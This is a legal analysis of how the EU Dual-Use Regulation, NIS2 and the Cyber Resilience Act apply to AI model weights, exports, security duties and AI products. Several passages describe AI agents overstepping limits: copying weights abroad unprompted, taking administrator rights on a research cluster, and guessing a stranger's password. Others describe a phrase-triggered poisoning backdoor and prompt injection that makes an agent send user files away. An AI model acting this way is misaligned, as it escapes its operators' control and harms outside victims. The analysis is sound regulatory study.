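Article 4 applies to any unlisted dual-use item that somebody may use for one of three purposes:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can deliver them, whatever the destination
- a "military end-use", if the purchasing or destination country is under an arms embargo
- parts for military items that left a Member State without the necessary licence.

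The exporter needs a licence once its national authority has told it that the item is, or may be, intended for such a use. If the exporter already knows of the use, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Member States may also pass laws that require a licence when the exporter has grounds for suspicion. Without such a law, suspicion alone creates no duty under Article 4.

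Article 4, the rule on weapons of mass destruction, fills a gap in the list. A model that designs an entirely new virus is hard to connect to any listed pathogen, but Article 4 applies if the recipient wants the virus as a weapon. However, the developer or the authority has to find out about that intent.

The military rule covers only three uses: incorporating the item into equipment on a national military list; using production, test or analytical equipment to develop, make or maintain such equipment; and using unfinished products in a factory that makes it. The rule covers a model built into a drone's targeting system, but probably not one that an army's general staff uses to plan operations, because the staff are not building it into equipment. If engineers used the model to design artillery shells, the authority would have to argue that a file of weights is "analytical equipment".

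The embargo must also be based on a Council decision or common position, a decision of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding UN Security Council resolution. The embargo on Russia meets this condition. The EU's arms embargo on China is based on a 1989 political declaration, so it is doubtful whether the military rule applies to China. In 2024, China received 25% by value of the dual-use exports made under individual and general licences, more than any other destination.

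The United States has used a similar notice on AI models. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes a government letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or transferring them to a foreigner anywhere in the world. Customers abroad regained access to the more popular of the two on 1 July, under stricter safeguards. An EU authority could also act by notice, without waiting for the list to be amended, and "may be intended" is a low threshold. But it would have to connect the export to one of Article 4's purposes, so it could not use the article to cut off every foreign customer.

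### Surveillance and repression

Article 5 controls unlisted cyber-surveillance items, which are specially designed to enable covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. The exporter needs a licence if the authority has told it that the item is or may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that learns of such a use through its own due diligence on the customer and the likely use must notify the authority. As with Article 4, Member States may extend the licence requirement to cases where the exporter suspects such a use.

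The words "specially designed" exclude a general assistant, even if a secret police force buys it to read intercepted messages. A developer that tuned the same model to pick out dissidents from those messages would have a cyber-surveillance item. Under the Commission's 2024 guidelines on Article 5, facial and emotion recognition technologies may qualify in some circumstances, so the article can apply to AI products, but mainly to specialised ones.

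In 2024, Member States received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items, including listed ones. Most concerned telecommunications interception systems, and 18 concerned intrusion software. The authorities granted 293 licences and refused 13.

### National lists

Article 9 allows a Member State to control an unlisted item for reasons of public security, including the prevention of terrorism, or for human rights reasons. It is the only one of these powers a government could use to list model weights as such. The exporter would then need a licence whatever it knew about the customer. The government must notify the Commission and the other Member States and give its reasons, but it does not need their consent.

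Article 10 lets other states require licences for exports of items on such a list. If Sweden listed the weights of powerful models, the French authority could tell the Paris developer that a particular export may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights, and the developer would then need a licence. The duty arises only when the authority informs the exporter, so an exporter that knows of such a use does not have to notify the authority.

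SIPRI (2021) described the expansion of controls on unlisted items, including emerging technologies, as one of the main changes in the 2021 reform. Governments have since used national lists mostly for hardware. The *Information Note* published in the Official Journal of the European Union in May 2026 records German and French controls on quantum computing, Dutch controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, and French controls on tear gas and certain helicopters. None of the measures it describes names AI models, although it does not reproduce the Swedish and Finnish lists in full. Latvia has the closest entry, which covers intelligence-service software whose special purpose is to secretly steal, erase or alter computer data. That could cover a hacking model tuned for such a service, if weights count as software.

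Two countries can also act without listing the item. Germany may restrict an individual transaction to avert a danger to its essential security interests, and Finland may require a licence for any dual-use item whose intended use significantly endangers public or national security. Either power would suit a dangerous general-purpose model better than a list entry, because the government would not have to define the model in advance.

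A national list can also be a first step towards an EU one. Most of Finland's entries became redundant when the November 2025 update of Annex I covered the same subject matter. A state that wanted to control weights could likewise start with a national list. Until other states followed, though, a company with offices in several countries could try to export the weights from one without such controls.

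### Technical assistance and transfers within the Union

A foreign licensee often needs technical help as well as the model file. Article 2 defines technical assistance as any technical service, including advice, training and instruction given electronically. Article 8 controls this assistance when a company gives it from the Union, or when a company established in the Union gives it abroad or to a foreign resident visiting the Union. The provider needs a licence if the authority has told it that the items concerned may be intended for one of Article 4's purposes. If the provider knows that the items are intended for such a purpose, it must notify the authority.

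By default, Article 8 covers only assistance related to listed items. It does not apply to helping a foreign company fine-tune an unlisted model unless the provider's Member State has extended the rule. It also exempts assistance in ten close partner countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, and sharing information that is already public.

Dual-use items normally move freely between Member States. Article 11 lets a state require a licence for a transfer to another Member State if three conditions hold:

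- The company or the authority knows that the item's final destination is outside the Union.
- A direct export to that destination would need a licence.
- Nobody will process the item in the second Member State.

This stops a company from avoiding one country's licensing office by sending an item through a neighbouring country. It adds no control over a model that the company could export directly without a licence. The processing condition comes from customs rules on the origin of goods, and a developer might argue that further training in the second country meets that condition.

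The national measures in the note show how uneven these powers are:

| Optional national power | Member States using it | France | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence on suspicion of a weapons or military purpose, Article 4(3) | 16 | No | Yes |
| Licence on suspicion of repressive surveillance, Article 5(3) | 10 | No | Yes |
| Controls on assistance with unlisted items, Article 8(4) | 7 | No | Yes |
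| Controls on assistance on suspicion alone, Article 8(5) | 6 | No | Yes |
| National controls on unlisted items, Article 9 | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| Controls on transfers within the Union, Article 11(2) | 14 | No | Yes |

These counts include Belgium where only some of its regions use a power.

### The transfer case

When the Paris developer copies its weights to its own server abroad, it exports them but will rarely need a licence. It is the end user, and it knows that it has no weapons programme. To require one, the authority would need some reason to think the copy was for somebody else. The regulation also has no general rule for what happens to the copy once it is abroad.

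If the developer instead licenses the weights to a foreign firm, its obligations depend on what it knows about the customer. If it knows that the firm will use the model in a biological weapons programme, it must notify the French authority and wait for a decision. If it only finds the firm's explanations odd, it has no such duty in France, though a Swedish company would need an export licence. French rules probably apply even though the weights leave from a Swedish data centre, because Article 12 gives licensing authority to the state where the exporter is established.

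Once the developer applies for an individual licence, the French authority must consult its Swedish counterpart because the weights are in Sweden. The Swedish authority normally has ten working days to object, and an objection binds France. This procedure does not apply to exports to the ten partner countries. It also requires an application, so Sweden cannot use it to object if France never requires a licence.

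If an outsider steals a model's weights and sends them abroad, the thief is the exporter, not the developer, because the exporter is the person who decides to transmit the file. The thief breaks export law if the transfer needed a licence, but that is unlikely to deter someone already willing to steal the weights. An employee who secretly sends a copy to a foreign contact is probably also the sole exporter. The Dual-Use Regulation does not penalise a developer for guarding an unlisted model badly.

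An AI agent might copy the weights to a foreign server without being told to. The agent cannot be an exporter, because the definition covers only people, companies and partnerships. The developer could argue that it never decided to transfer the weights, but that argument would be weaker if it had given the agent permission to choose where to store its files.

Remote access is the most doubtful case. The developer can argue that it has made nothing available "in an electronic form" because the weights stay in Sweden and the customer never obtains them. On this reading, making software available covers only downloads that the recipient starts. An authority could reply that people ordinarily call software available when they can use it online, and that a remote model helps a weapons designer about as much as a copy would.

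The developer's reading is better supported. Under the authority's reading, every foreign login to dual-use software hosted in the Union would be an export, and the legislature would probably have said so more plainly if it had wanted that. Recital 11 mentions transmissions to a cloud but not the use of software that stays in one.

Even if a model is not listed, an answer that contains technology controlled by Annex I could itself be an export, wherever the weights are. A service that advises a foreign laboratory on running a listed fermenter could also be providing technical assistance, which includes instruction by electronic means. Article 8 would impose a duty on the developer only if it knew of a weapons purpose or the authority informed it of one. A developer whose model handles millions of automated conversations may never learn of such a purpose unless it monitors them.

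### Licences, refusals and detection

National authorities issue the licences and enforce the rules. In France the authority is the economy ministry's dual-use goods office (SBDU), and in Sweden it is mainly the Inspectorate of Strategic Products. Each country also sets its own penalties. Germany can fine a company up to €40 million, while Denmark sets no fixed amount for fines and provides for up to two years in prison, or six in aggravated cases.

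Member States approved dual-use trade worth €77.6 billion in 2024, under 133,470 authorisations and notifications. Most were uses of general licences, which let exporters ship without applying each time. Member States granted 18,549 individual licences and reported 487 refusals. The category "other/non-listed" made up €3.2 billion, or 9%, of the value of individual licences, so controls outside the list are in regular use. The European Commission gives no separate figure for AI models.

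About 415 full-time staff administered the controls across the Union that year. The authorities carried out 1,353 compliance audits, recorded 270 infringements (up from 192 in 2023) and imposed 144 penalties. These figures do not separate electronic transfers from shipments of goods, so they do not measure how often authorities catch illegal uploads.

Exports of model weights are hard to detect because a file does not pass through customs. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that export controls work reasonably well for material, traceable objects, and that openly released weights are closer to encryption software than to centrifuges. It recommends controlling hardware instead. The comparison to encryption software fits unreleased frontier models less well, because only a few companies have one, the file is large, and a careful developer logs every copy, so an auditor knows where to look.

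Under end-use controls, even good logs cannot show whether a developer needed a licence. They can prove that the weights went to a firm in another country, but the need for a licence depends on what the firm intended and what the developer knew. The evidence for that is in contracts, emails and perhaps intelligence reports, so such a case is much harder to prove than one in which an inspector finds a listed machine in a crate.

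### The evaluation of the regulation

The Commission launched an overall evaluation of the regulation in June 2026 to identify shortcomings (European Commission, *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports*, 2026). The evaluation also covers the controls on cyber-surveillance. The public consultation ran from 23 July to 15 October, with separate surveys for businesses and researchers (European Commission, *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*).

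MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reported that the Commission thinks changes may be needed to address emerging security threats while reducing the burden on businesses. Those aims could conflict for AI developers, since a licence requirement triggered by suspicion would catch more dangerous transfers but also require more checks on ordinary customers. *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, adds that the evaluation will consider effects on innovation and international research.

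Under the regulation, the Commission has until September 2028 to report, and it has not yet published any findings. Two changes would matter most for unlisted models. The Union could adopt a single rule on suspicion, so that a developer's duties no longer depended on whether its head office was in Paris or Stockholm. It could also state whether remote use of software is an export. Developers would then know whether the regulation covers a foreign customer's access to a model whose weights stay in Sweden.

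## Which AI developers are regulated entities under NIS2

Unlike export law, NIS2 (*Directive (EU) 2022/2555*), the EU's general cybersecurity law, can sometimes penalise a developer for guarding its models badly. It regulates organisations, selected by sector and size, rather than their products. A regulated organisation must protect all the computer systems it uses, including those that store unreleased models. But AI development is not a listed sector, so a developer is covered only if it fits a category meant for another kind of business.

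### Sector and size

Article 2(1) covers organisations that are of a type named in Annex I or II, are at least medium-sized, and provide services or carry out activities in the Union. Annex I contains eleven sectors "of high criticality", such as energy, banking and digital infrastructure. Annex II adds seven others, including food, manufacturing and research. The health sector in Annex I includes companies that develop medicines, but neither annex has an equivalent entry for companies that develop AI models.

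Under the Commission recommendation that NIS2 uses to measure size, an organisation is at least medium-sized if it has 50 or more staff, or if its turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. A laboratory with 40 staff, no sales and €1 billion of chips is therefore small, unless it belongs to a larger group whose staff and finances count towards its own. NIS2 also covers some small organisations because of their importance, but normally only if they are of a type it lists.

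An organisation of a type listed in Annex I is an "essential entity" if it is larger than medium-sized, meaning that it has at least 250 staff, or a turnover above €50 million and a balance sheet above €43 million. Most other organisations covered by NIS2 are "important entities". Both have the same security duties, but authorities supervise essential entities more closely and can impose larger fines on them.

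Article 5 lets Member States adopt stricter rules, so a national parliament could probably add AI developers to its own list of regulated entities. Otherwise, a developer is regulated only if it fits one of the existing categories.

### Selling access to a model

Annex I includes providers of cloud computing services, and a developer that sells access to a model through an API may be one. The definition in Article 6(30) has several elements:

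- **A digital service.** This is a service normally provided for payment, electronically, at a distance and at the user's request. An API plainly qualifies.
- **On-demand administration.** Customers can obtain computing capability themselves, without any action by the provider's staff. An API customer opens an account, chooses a model and sends requests.
- **Broad remote access.** Customers reach the service over a network from ordinary devices.
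- **A scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources.** The provider adjusts capacity to demand, and many customers use the same equipment while the provider processes each one's work separately. Developers normally run hosted models this way.

Administration is the doubtful element, because an API customer receives answers without controlling a pool of machines, and somebody chatting with an assistant administers nothing in the ordinary sense. But recital 33 counts applications among the "computing resources" and expressly includes software as a service, in which customers use a program that runs on the provider's computers. Finland's National Cyber Security Centre, which supervises cloud providers there, relies on the same recital in its guidance, *Digital infrastructure, digital services and ICT services*, though the guidance does not mention AI models.

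On this approach, a business API is very probably a cloud service, and a paid chatbot is likely to be one too. A large developer with an API is therefore probably an essential entity. The recital's wording would also make nearly every online application a cloud service, which is a fair criticism of the recital. A developer that only publishes its weights, or licenses copies of them, does not provide a cloud service, because the model runs on other people's computers.

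A chatbot that searches the web might also count as an online search engine, which EU law defines as a service that searches, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. Search engines are in Annex II, so this classification would make the developer only an important entity.

### Data centres and managed services

Annex I also lists providers of data centre services, which house, connect and operate IT equipment, together with its power supply and cooling. Recital 35 excludes data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. If the Paris developer owns the Swedish data centre and uses it only for its own training, it is not a data centre service provider. If it rents space there, the landlord is the regulated entity. The landlord must protect the building, the power supply and the network, but it does not decide which of the developer's staff can open the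 weights file. A developer that rented out spare chips to other companies would become a provider itself.

A managed service provider installs, runs or maintains other organisations' IT systems, on site or remotely. According to NCSC-FI, the essential feature is outsourcing, and supplying software for the customer's own use does not seem to qualify. A coding assistant would therefore not be a managed service. A developer that contracted to run a customer's network with its AI agents would probably be a managed service provider, since the definition does not require humans to do the work. If the agents also handled the customer's cybersecurity, the developer would be a managed security service provider.

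These categories all require outside customers, so none of them covers a company that only trains models and uses them internally.

### Research organisations

The last category in Annex II is research organisations. Article 6(41) defines a research organisation as an entity whose "primary goal" is to do applied research or experimental development in order to exploit the results commercially, and it excludes educational institutions. Recital 36 refers to the OECD's Frascati Manual, which defines experimental development as systematic work that produces new knowledge and aims at new or better products or processes.

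An AI laboratory that has not yet sold anything seems to fit NIS2's definition of a research organisation. Its staff work on experimental development, and its investors expect a commercial return. The definition requires only an intention to exploit the results, not an existing product. Keeping a model in-house would not necessarily take the company outside the definition. Recital 36 treats the development of a process as a commercial use, so a company that uses its unreleased model to build other products is still exploiting its research commercially.

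The main objection to classing AI developers as research organisations is that research may not be their "primary goal". A developer can say that it does research only in order to sell AI services. Car makers and software companies also do a great deal of experimental development, and few people would call them research organisations. The typical research organisation is probably a contract research firm or an applied research institute. The objection is strong for a company with a large service open to the public but weak for one with no service, since research is almost everything that company does.

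A commercial laboratory without customers probably counts as a research organisation under NIS2 if it is large enough, but no court has decided the point. A non-profit laboratory that publishes its results with no commercial aim would not count. Research and development before release, which the AI Act excludes, could therefore bring a commercial developer under NIS2.

### Training clusters and stored weights

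Under Article 21, regulated entities must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the systems they use for their operations or for providing their services. This covers a regulated AI developer's training cluster, which is part of its operations even though it serves no customers. Article 6(1) counts data stored on a system as part of that system, and Article 6(2) defines security to include the confidentiality of those data. The duty therefore covers model weights stored on a disk in Sweden, and copying them without permission is a security failure even if every machine keeps working.

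The measures must include at least:

- risk analysis, incident handling, backups and crisis management
- checks on the security of direct suppliers
- secure development and the handling of software flaws
- training, encryption, access control and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication.

The appropriate level of protection depends on the state of the art, the cost, the entity's size and exposure to risk, and the likelihood and severity of incidents, including their "societal and economic impact". Stealing a model that can attack hospital software would have a far greater impact on society than stealing a translation model. An authority could therefore require better protection for the more dangerous model. The GDPR gives authorities no clear basis for doing so.

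The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets more detailed requirements for some types of entity, including cloud, data centre and managed service providers. These elaborate on the ten kinds of measure in Article 21 and include separating networks, limiting administrator accounts, and logging traffic in and out. The regulation doesn't apply to research organisations, so a laboratory that falls under NIS2 only because of its research has to work from the more general wording of national law. Neither the directive nor the implementing regulation sets a specific standard for model weights.

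Under Article 20, an entity's management body must approve and oversee the security measures, its members must take cybersecurity training, and national law must allow them to be held liable for the entity's infringements. Under Recital 128, Member States need not make managers liable for third parties' losses.

NIS2 applies these duties to each company in a group separately. A developer could therefore put its public service in one company and its training in another, and the first would have to protect only the systems it used itself. But a subsidiary that only developed models for the group to sell would fit the definition of a research organisation better than the whole group did, so the developer might gain only lighter supervision from the split.

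### Intruders and the developer's own agents

NIS2 protects computer systems. It does not require a developer to find out whether its model can attack other people's systems, or to restrict what the model can do. A developer with a secure cluster could train a model to write malicious software without breaching the directive.

The same security measures may still help contain an agent. Article 21 requires an "all-hazards approach", and an incident is any event that compromises data or services, whatever its cause. When OpenAI's agents took administrator rights on one of the company's research clusters, they compromised its systems just as a human intruder would have. A regulated developer must manage that risk, for example by separating test machines from the rest of its network and restricting their outgoing connections. The measures must also limit the effects of incidents on "other services",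 which arguably include another company's servers that the agents reach after breaking out.

The argument fails when the agents do not break out of anything, as may have been the case in the Gemini tests that Google disclosed in September. If a developer deliberately gives an agent internet access and the agent uses it to guess a stranger's password, the developer's systems have worked as intended. The incident then affects only the victim's systems, and the victim, rather than the developer, may have to report it.

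### Supervision and fines

Authorities can inspect an essential entity at any time, carry out random checks and order regular security audits. They can act against an important entity only once they have evidence or an indication that it is not complying. In both cases they can demand documents, give binding instructions, order the entity to stop conduct that infringes the directive, and impose fines. Each Member State sets its own maximum fine, which can be higher than the figures below but not lower.

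| | Developer that sells API access | Developer with no outside customers |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely category | Cloud computing service provider | Research organisation |
| Strength of the argument | Strong for business APIs, weaker for chatbots | Plausible but untested |
| Status if the developer is large | Essential entity | Important entity |
| Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 | Applies | Does not apply |
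| Supervision | At any time | After signs of non-compliance |
| Maximum fine must be at least | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the percentages come to €200 million and €140 million. If the data protection authority has already fined the developer for the same conduct under the GDPR, the cybersecurity authority cannot fine it again, though it can still use its other powers.

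If an essential entity ignores an order past the deadline, the authority can ask a court or other competent body to bar its chief executive temporarily from managerial work. It can also seek the suspension of a certification or authorisation, but this would rarely affect training, which does not require authorisation. None of the listed powers is directed at training itself, but an authority could stop a training run indirectly by ordering the developer to stop using a cluster it had not properly secured.

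### The three test cases

In the training case, if the Paris developer already sells access to an earlier model, it is probably an essential entity and must secure the Swedish cluster even though the new model has no users. Article 26 puts cloud providers under the authority of the Member State where they predominantly take their cybersecurity decisions, presumably France for this developer. The French authority can ask its Swedish counterpart to inspect the data centre. If the developer offers no service, it has these duties only as a research organisation, and French authorities would supervise it because it is established in France.

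The result is the same for internal use, but NIS2 may also affect a developer with outside customers through its contracts. A bank or hospital that is itself a regulated entity must consider the security of its direct suppliers, including how securely they develop their products, so it may ask about the developer's internal agents. A developer with no customers would not be affected in this indirect way.

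NIS2 does not prohibit any of the transfers in the transfer case, but affects them in different ways:

- **Copy to the developer's own foreign server:** the developer still uses the server for its operations, so the duty to protect the weights continues, though a European authority would struggle to inspect the machine.
- **Licence to a foreign firm:** the developer must protect its own copy and the delivery. It has no duty to secure the licensee's computers, because the supply-chain rules concern an entity's suppliers and not its customers.
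- **Theft:** the theft does not in itself prove an infringement, because the duty is to take appropriate measures, not to prevent every loss. But an authority can investigate and fine a developer whose measures were inadequate.
- **Remote access for a foreign customer:** selling this access probably makes the developer a cloud provider, even if it has no customers in the Union, because it carries out its activities there.

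NIS2 therefore addresses the theft of weights more directly than the other laws discussed so far, but it barely covers transfers that the developer chooses to make.

### National laws

NIS2 is a directive, so these duties depend on national legislation, much of which came after the October 2024 deadline. The Commission opened infringement procedures against 23 Member States in November 2024, and in May 2025 it sent 19 of them a reasoned opinion, the last formal step before it can go to court (Bright Defense, *NIS2 Addresses EU Compliance Gaps*, 2026). France and Sweden were in both groups. The German provisions have applied since 6 December 2025, according to Hessel and Schneider in *Cybersecurity*, and Sweden's law followed in January 2026. The French bill was still before parliament at the start of 2026, and some states had still not implemented the directive after the Commission's January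 proposal, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Easing the NIS2 Burden*.

Without a French law in force, the Paris developer has no enforceable security duties under NIS2. The implementing regulation applies directly, but it only specifies measures that national law must require. A Swedish law would not impose these duties either if the developer is a cloud provider with its main establishment in France.

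National laws also differ in content. Germany's lets an organisation disregard listed activities that are negligible to its overall business, so a developer that rented out a few spare chips might be regulated in other member states but not in Germany. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2026), whose members would benefit from lighter rules, complains that such differences raise costs and produce duplicate reports without a matching gain in security.

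### The 2026 proposal to amend NIS2

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (January 2026) would make targeted amendments to NIS2. The new types of entity it describes include providers of digital identity wallets and operators of submarine data cables, but not AI developers. The explanatory memorandum describes AI as a tool that state attackers use to scale up their operations. Morrison Foerster concluded that the core security duties would not materially change.

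Three of the amendments would still affect AI developers. One would create a category of "small mid-cap" companies, which have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. These companies would normally become important entities instead of essential ones. A laboratory with 600 staff and billions of euros in computing equipment would qualify if its turnover were within the limit. It would then no longer face routine inspections, regardless of how dangerous its models were.

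Where the Commission has adopted detailed technical requirements, Member States could no longer add their own. France, for example, could not impose extra rules on how cloud providers store frontier model weights. The Commission could impose such rules across the EU through an implementing act, and it could also adopt one for research organisations, which have none at present. This would be the quickest way to create an EU security standard for weights without amending the directive, though the Commission has not proposed it.

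Companies could also have their cybersecurity certified under an EU scheme. Authorities could not then order targeted audits of the requirements that the certificate covered. For an AI developer, the effect would depend largely on whether the scheme tested the protection of model weights or only ordinary office and cloud security.

The proposal has moved slowly. According to the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2026), dated 22 May, the governments were only about to begin reading through the NIS2 amendments. Tar (2026), in *Supply chains, certification key to EU cyber law overhaul, lead lawmaker says*, reports that in August the Parliament's lead member on the package, Markéta Gregorová, set out priorities including certification, technology supply chains and a larger role for ENISA. Member States would have twelve months to change their laws after the amendments entered into force,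 so the changes are unlikely to apply before 2028. Article 40 of NIS2 requires the Commission to review how the directive is working by 17 October 2027, including whether its sectors and size limits are still appropriate. That review could consider whether to list AI developers.

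## Products with digital elements under the Cyber Resilience Act

Unlike NIS2, which regulates organisations, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (Regulation 2024/2847) sets security requirements for hardware and software on the EU market. It applies to developers of any size, but only if they supply a product to somebody else.

The Commission approved guidance on the Act in July 2026 and published it in the Official Journal on 17 November (InfoEUROPA, *Orientaciones sobre la aplicación del Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia*, 2026). The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale, to follow it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

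### Whether a weights file is software

Under Article 3, a product with digital elements is hardware or software together with any "remote data processing" it relies on. Components sold separately also count. Under Article 2, the Act applies only if the product's intended or foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. Almost any program on an ordinary computer meets that condition.

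The Act defines software as "the part of an electronic information system which consists of computer code" but does not define computer code. According to *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an independent summary on cyberresilienceact.eu, the Commission reads the term to cover machine code, which a processor executes, and source code, which programmers write. Weights are neither, and Recital 17 mentions openly shared "software and data" as separate things, which suggests that weights, as a file of numbers, are data.

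A court might instead treat the weights and the program that runs them as one product, as it might under export law. The Act's purpose supports this reading, because otherwise a company could sell a model containing a hidden backdoor with no security duties for it. No court has decided the point, and the literal reading is stronger for a file that contains only numbers.

Model downloads often include code for running the model as well as its weights, and files in some older formats can execute instructions when opened. That code is software, and a developer that sells code and weights as one product has to secure the whole package.

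### Websites, APIs and apps

Remote data processing is processing at a distance by software that the manufacturer designed, or had designed, and without which the product could not perform one of its functions. The Act covers it only as part of a product.

Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that, under the guidance, software is a product if the supplier gives it to users and it runs on their side. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* makes the same distinction between a downloaded app and software that people only access remotely. Chatbots used in a web browser and plain APIs are therefore outside the Act. Recital 12 leaves online software services to NIS2.

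A hosted model becomes part of a product covered by the Act if its developer also makes a phone or desktop app that needs the model to answer users' questions. Recital 11 gives nearly the same example, a mobile app that needs an API provided by its manufacturer. The same model on the same servers can therefore be covered when someone uses it through the app but not when they use it through a browser.

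| How customers get the model | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Website or API only | Outside |
| The developer's own app, with the model on its servers | The app and the hosted model service are one product |
| An app that runs the model on the customer's device | The app, including the weights, is a product |
| Weights alone, for a fee | Unsettled, and probably outside if the file contains only numbers |
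| Another company's app that calls the developer's API | The app is a product, but the model is not part of it |

In the last situation, the app's maker must still consider the model in its own risk assessment. The law firm CMS finds in *AI in every product* that it makes little legal difference whether a business adds AI through a commercial API or an open model.

The Act covers the hosted part of a product only as far as the product needs it. Recital 11 excludes measures to protect the manufacturer's network as a whole, so the Act covers the service that handles the app's requests but not a separate training cluster.

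### No trigger for a company's own use

The Cyber Resilience Act applies only to products that a company makes available on the Union market. Unlike the AI Act, it does not apply when a company puts a system into service for its own use. Article 3 defines a manufacturer as somebody who markets a product under its own name or trademark. A coding assistant that a developer builds for its own engineers is therefore outside the Cyber Resilience Act, even if thousands of them use it every day.

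Recital 16 confirms this for software that public administrations develop exclusively for their own use. It does not mention companies, but that omission does not remove Article 3's requirement of supply. The answer is less certain if one company in a group supplies the tool to another, because the two are separate legal persons.

Article 4 lets a manufacturer supply unfinished software that does not comply with the Act for as long as testing requires, if a visible sign marks it as a non-compliant test version. Recital 37 adds that the manufacturer should assess the risks first and meet the security requirements as far as possible. A "preview" that customers use for ordinary work for a year would be hard to defend as a test version.

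### Development duties that come with a sale

Under Article 13, a manufacturer that places a product on the market must ensure that the product has been designed, developed and produced securely. Because the duty arises only when the product is placed on the market, an authority cannot use it to stop a training run. But a developer that plans to sell an app has to prepare evidence of compliance while it builds the product.

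- **Risk assessment:** the manufacturer must analyse the product's cybersecurity risks and use the results during planning, design, development, production, delivery and maintenance.
- **Secure design and production:** Annex I requires protection against unauthorised access, secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities at the time of supply. The manufacturer must also check components from other suppliers.
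- **Vulnerability handling:** the manufacturer must fix flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. It must also keep a list of software components, though this would not normally record training data.
- **Technical documentation:** the file must contain the risk assessment and describe how the company developed and produced the product. The company must keep it for at least ten years and give it to an authority on a reasoned request.

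The first European standard supporting these duties appeared on 18 November. It covers security from design to decommissioning, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

An attacker could plant documents in a coding model's training data so that the model writes insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. If the developer sells the model in a desktop app, this backdoor is a vulnerability under Article 3, which defines the term as a weakness or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The developer must not sell the app if it knows about the backdoor, and if it finds out later, it must fix the problem, perhaps by retraining the model or returning to an earlier version.

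If an attacker only copies the training data, the finished app is no less secure, and NIS2 or the GDPR governs the breach rather than the Cyber Resilience Act. The same is true if the developer discards a poisoned model or uses it only in-house.

A tampered internal coding model is a harder case because it is a tool for making products, not a component of them. But the flaws it writes can reach customers. In 2020, attackers who had compromised the system SolarWinds used to assemble its network software hid malicious code in an update, which as many as 18,000 customers received. A coding model with permission to change a product's code is in a similar position, so the duty of secure production probably requires the manufacturer to protect the model, restrict its permissions and check its work. The Act imposes no such duty when the model writes code only for internal use, including code that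 trains other models the company never sells.

Later changes can also bring a new model within these duties. If a manufacturer substantially modifies a product, it must assess the product again as if it were new. According to Cyberresilienceact.eu's summary, the Commission judges whether a change is substantial by its effect on cybersecurity risk, not by its size. Replacing an app's model with a slightly more fluent one may not count, but replacing it with an agent that can run commands on the customer's computer very likely would, unless the original risk assessment already covered that.

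### High-risk AI systems

Some products with digital elements are also high-risk AI systems, which must meet the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, such a product is treated as meeting that requirement if it satisfies Annex I and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires. The developer must still prove accuracy and robustness separately. The developer generally follows the AI Act's assessment procedure, but some security-critical products must go through the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter one.

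Recital 77 of the AI Act lists data poisoning among the risks that the security assessment of products with digital elements should consider, which supports treating a poisoned training set as a product security problem. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover the AI Act's separate duties for systemic-risk models, so a secure app does not prove that its developer has adequately protected the model's weights against theft. Orrick reports that the Commission may issue more guidance for manufacturers subject to both the Cyber Resilience Act and other product laws.

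### Open weights

Under the Act, software is free and open-source if its source code is openly shared and its licence grants all the rights needed to access, use, modify and redistribute it freely. Such software is outside the Act unless its manufacturer monetises it. The Act may cover other software even if it is free of charge, provided the company supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

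Published weights fit this definition poorly. Users can modify them by further training but cannot rebuild the model without the training code and data, so the developer has probably not shared the "source". Licences that prohibit certain uses, such as Meta's for Llama, do not meet the second condition. A company that publishes a model under such a licence would have the full duties of a manufacturer if the download counts as software. Under export law, the model would probably still be in the public domain.

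A developer that uses a fully open licence may still be monetising the model. Recital 15 gives the example of a company that supplies software as a platform for selling its other services. Free weights that lead customers to the developer's paid hosting are a similar case.

The Act also has a lighter regime for open-source software stewards, which are organisations other than the manufacturer that give sustained support to particular open-source products intended for commercial use. A foundation that maintains an open model could be a steward if the model counts as software. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with authorities, but authorities cannot fine them. Under recital 20, a platform such as Hugging Face does not make a model available on the market merely by hosting it.

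### Secure products and dangerous models

Most of Annex I protects a product and its users from attackers. A desktop assistant with strong encryption and timely security updates can meet these requirements even if its model is very good at breaking into hospital software.

Some failures concern both security and safety. If a web page contains hidden instructions that make an agent send its user's files to a stranger, an attacker has exploited a weakness in the product, and the manufacturer must deal with it. The Act less clearly covers cases where a user persuades the model to write malicious software. The developer's safeguards have failed, but the user's computer and data are as secure as before. However, the Act's wide definition of a cyber threat includes harm to "other persons", so an authority could argue that this failure is also a vulnerability.

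Two provisions address harm to outsiders more directly. Annex I requires products to minimise their negative impact on the availability of services that other devices or networks provide. That would cover an agent that overloads a stranger's server, but not one that copies data from it without disrupting it. Article 57 allows authorities to act against a product that complies with the Act but still presents a significant cybersecurity risk and a risk to people's safety or another public interest. They can order the manufacturer to remove the risk, withdraw the product or recall it.

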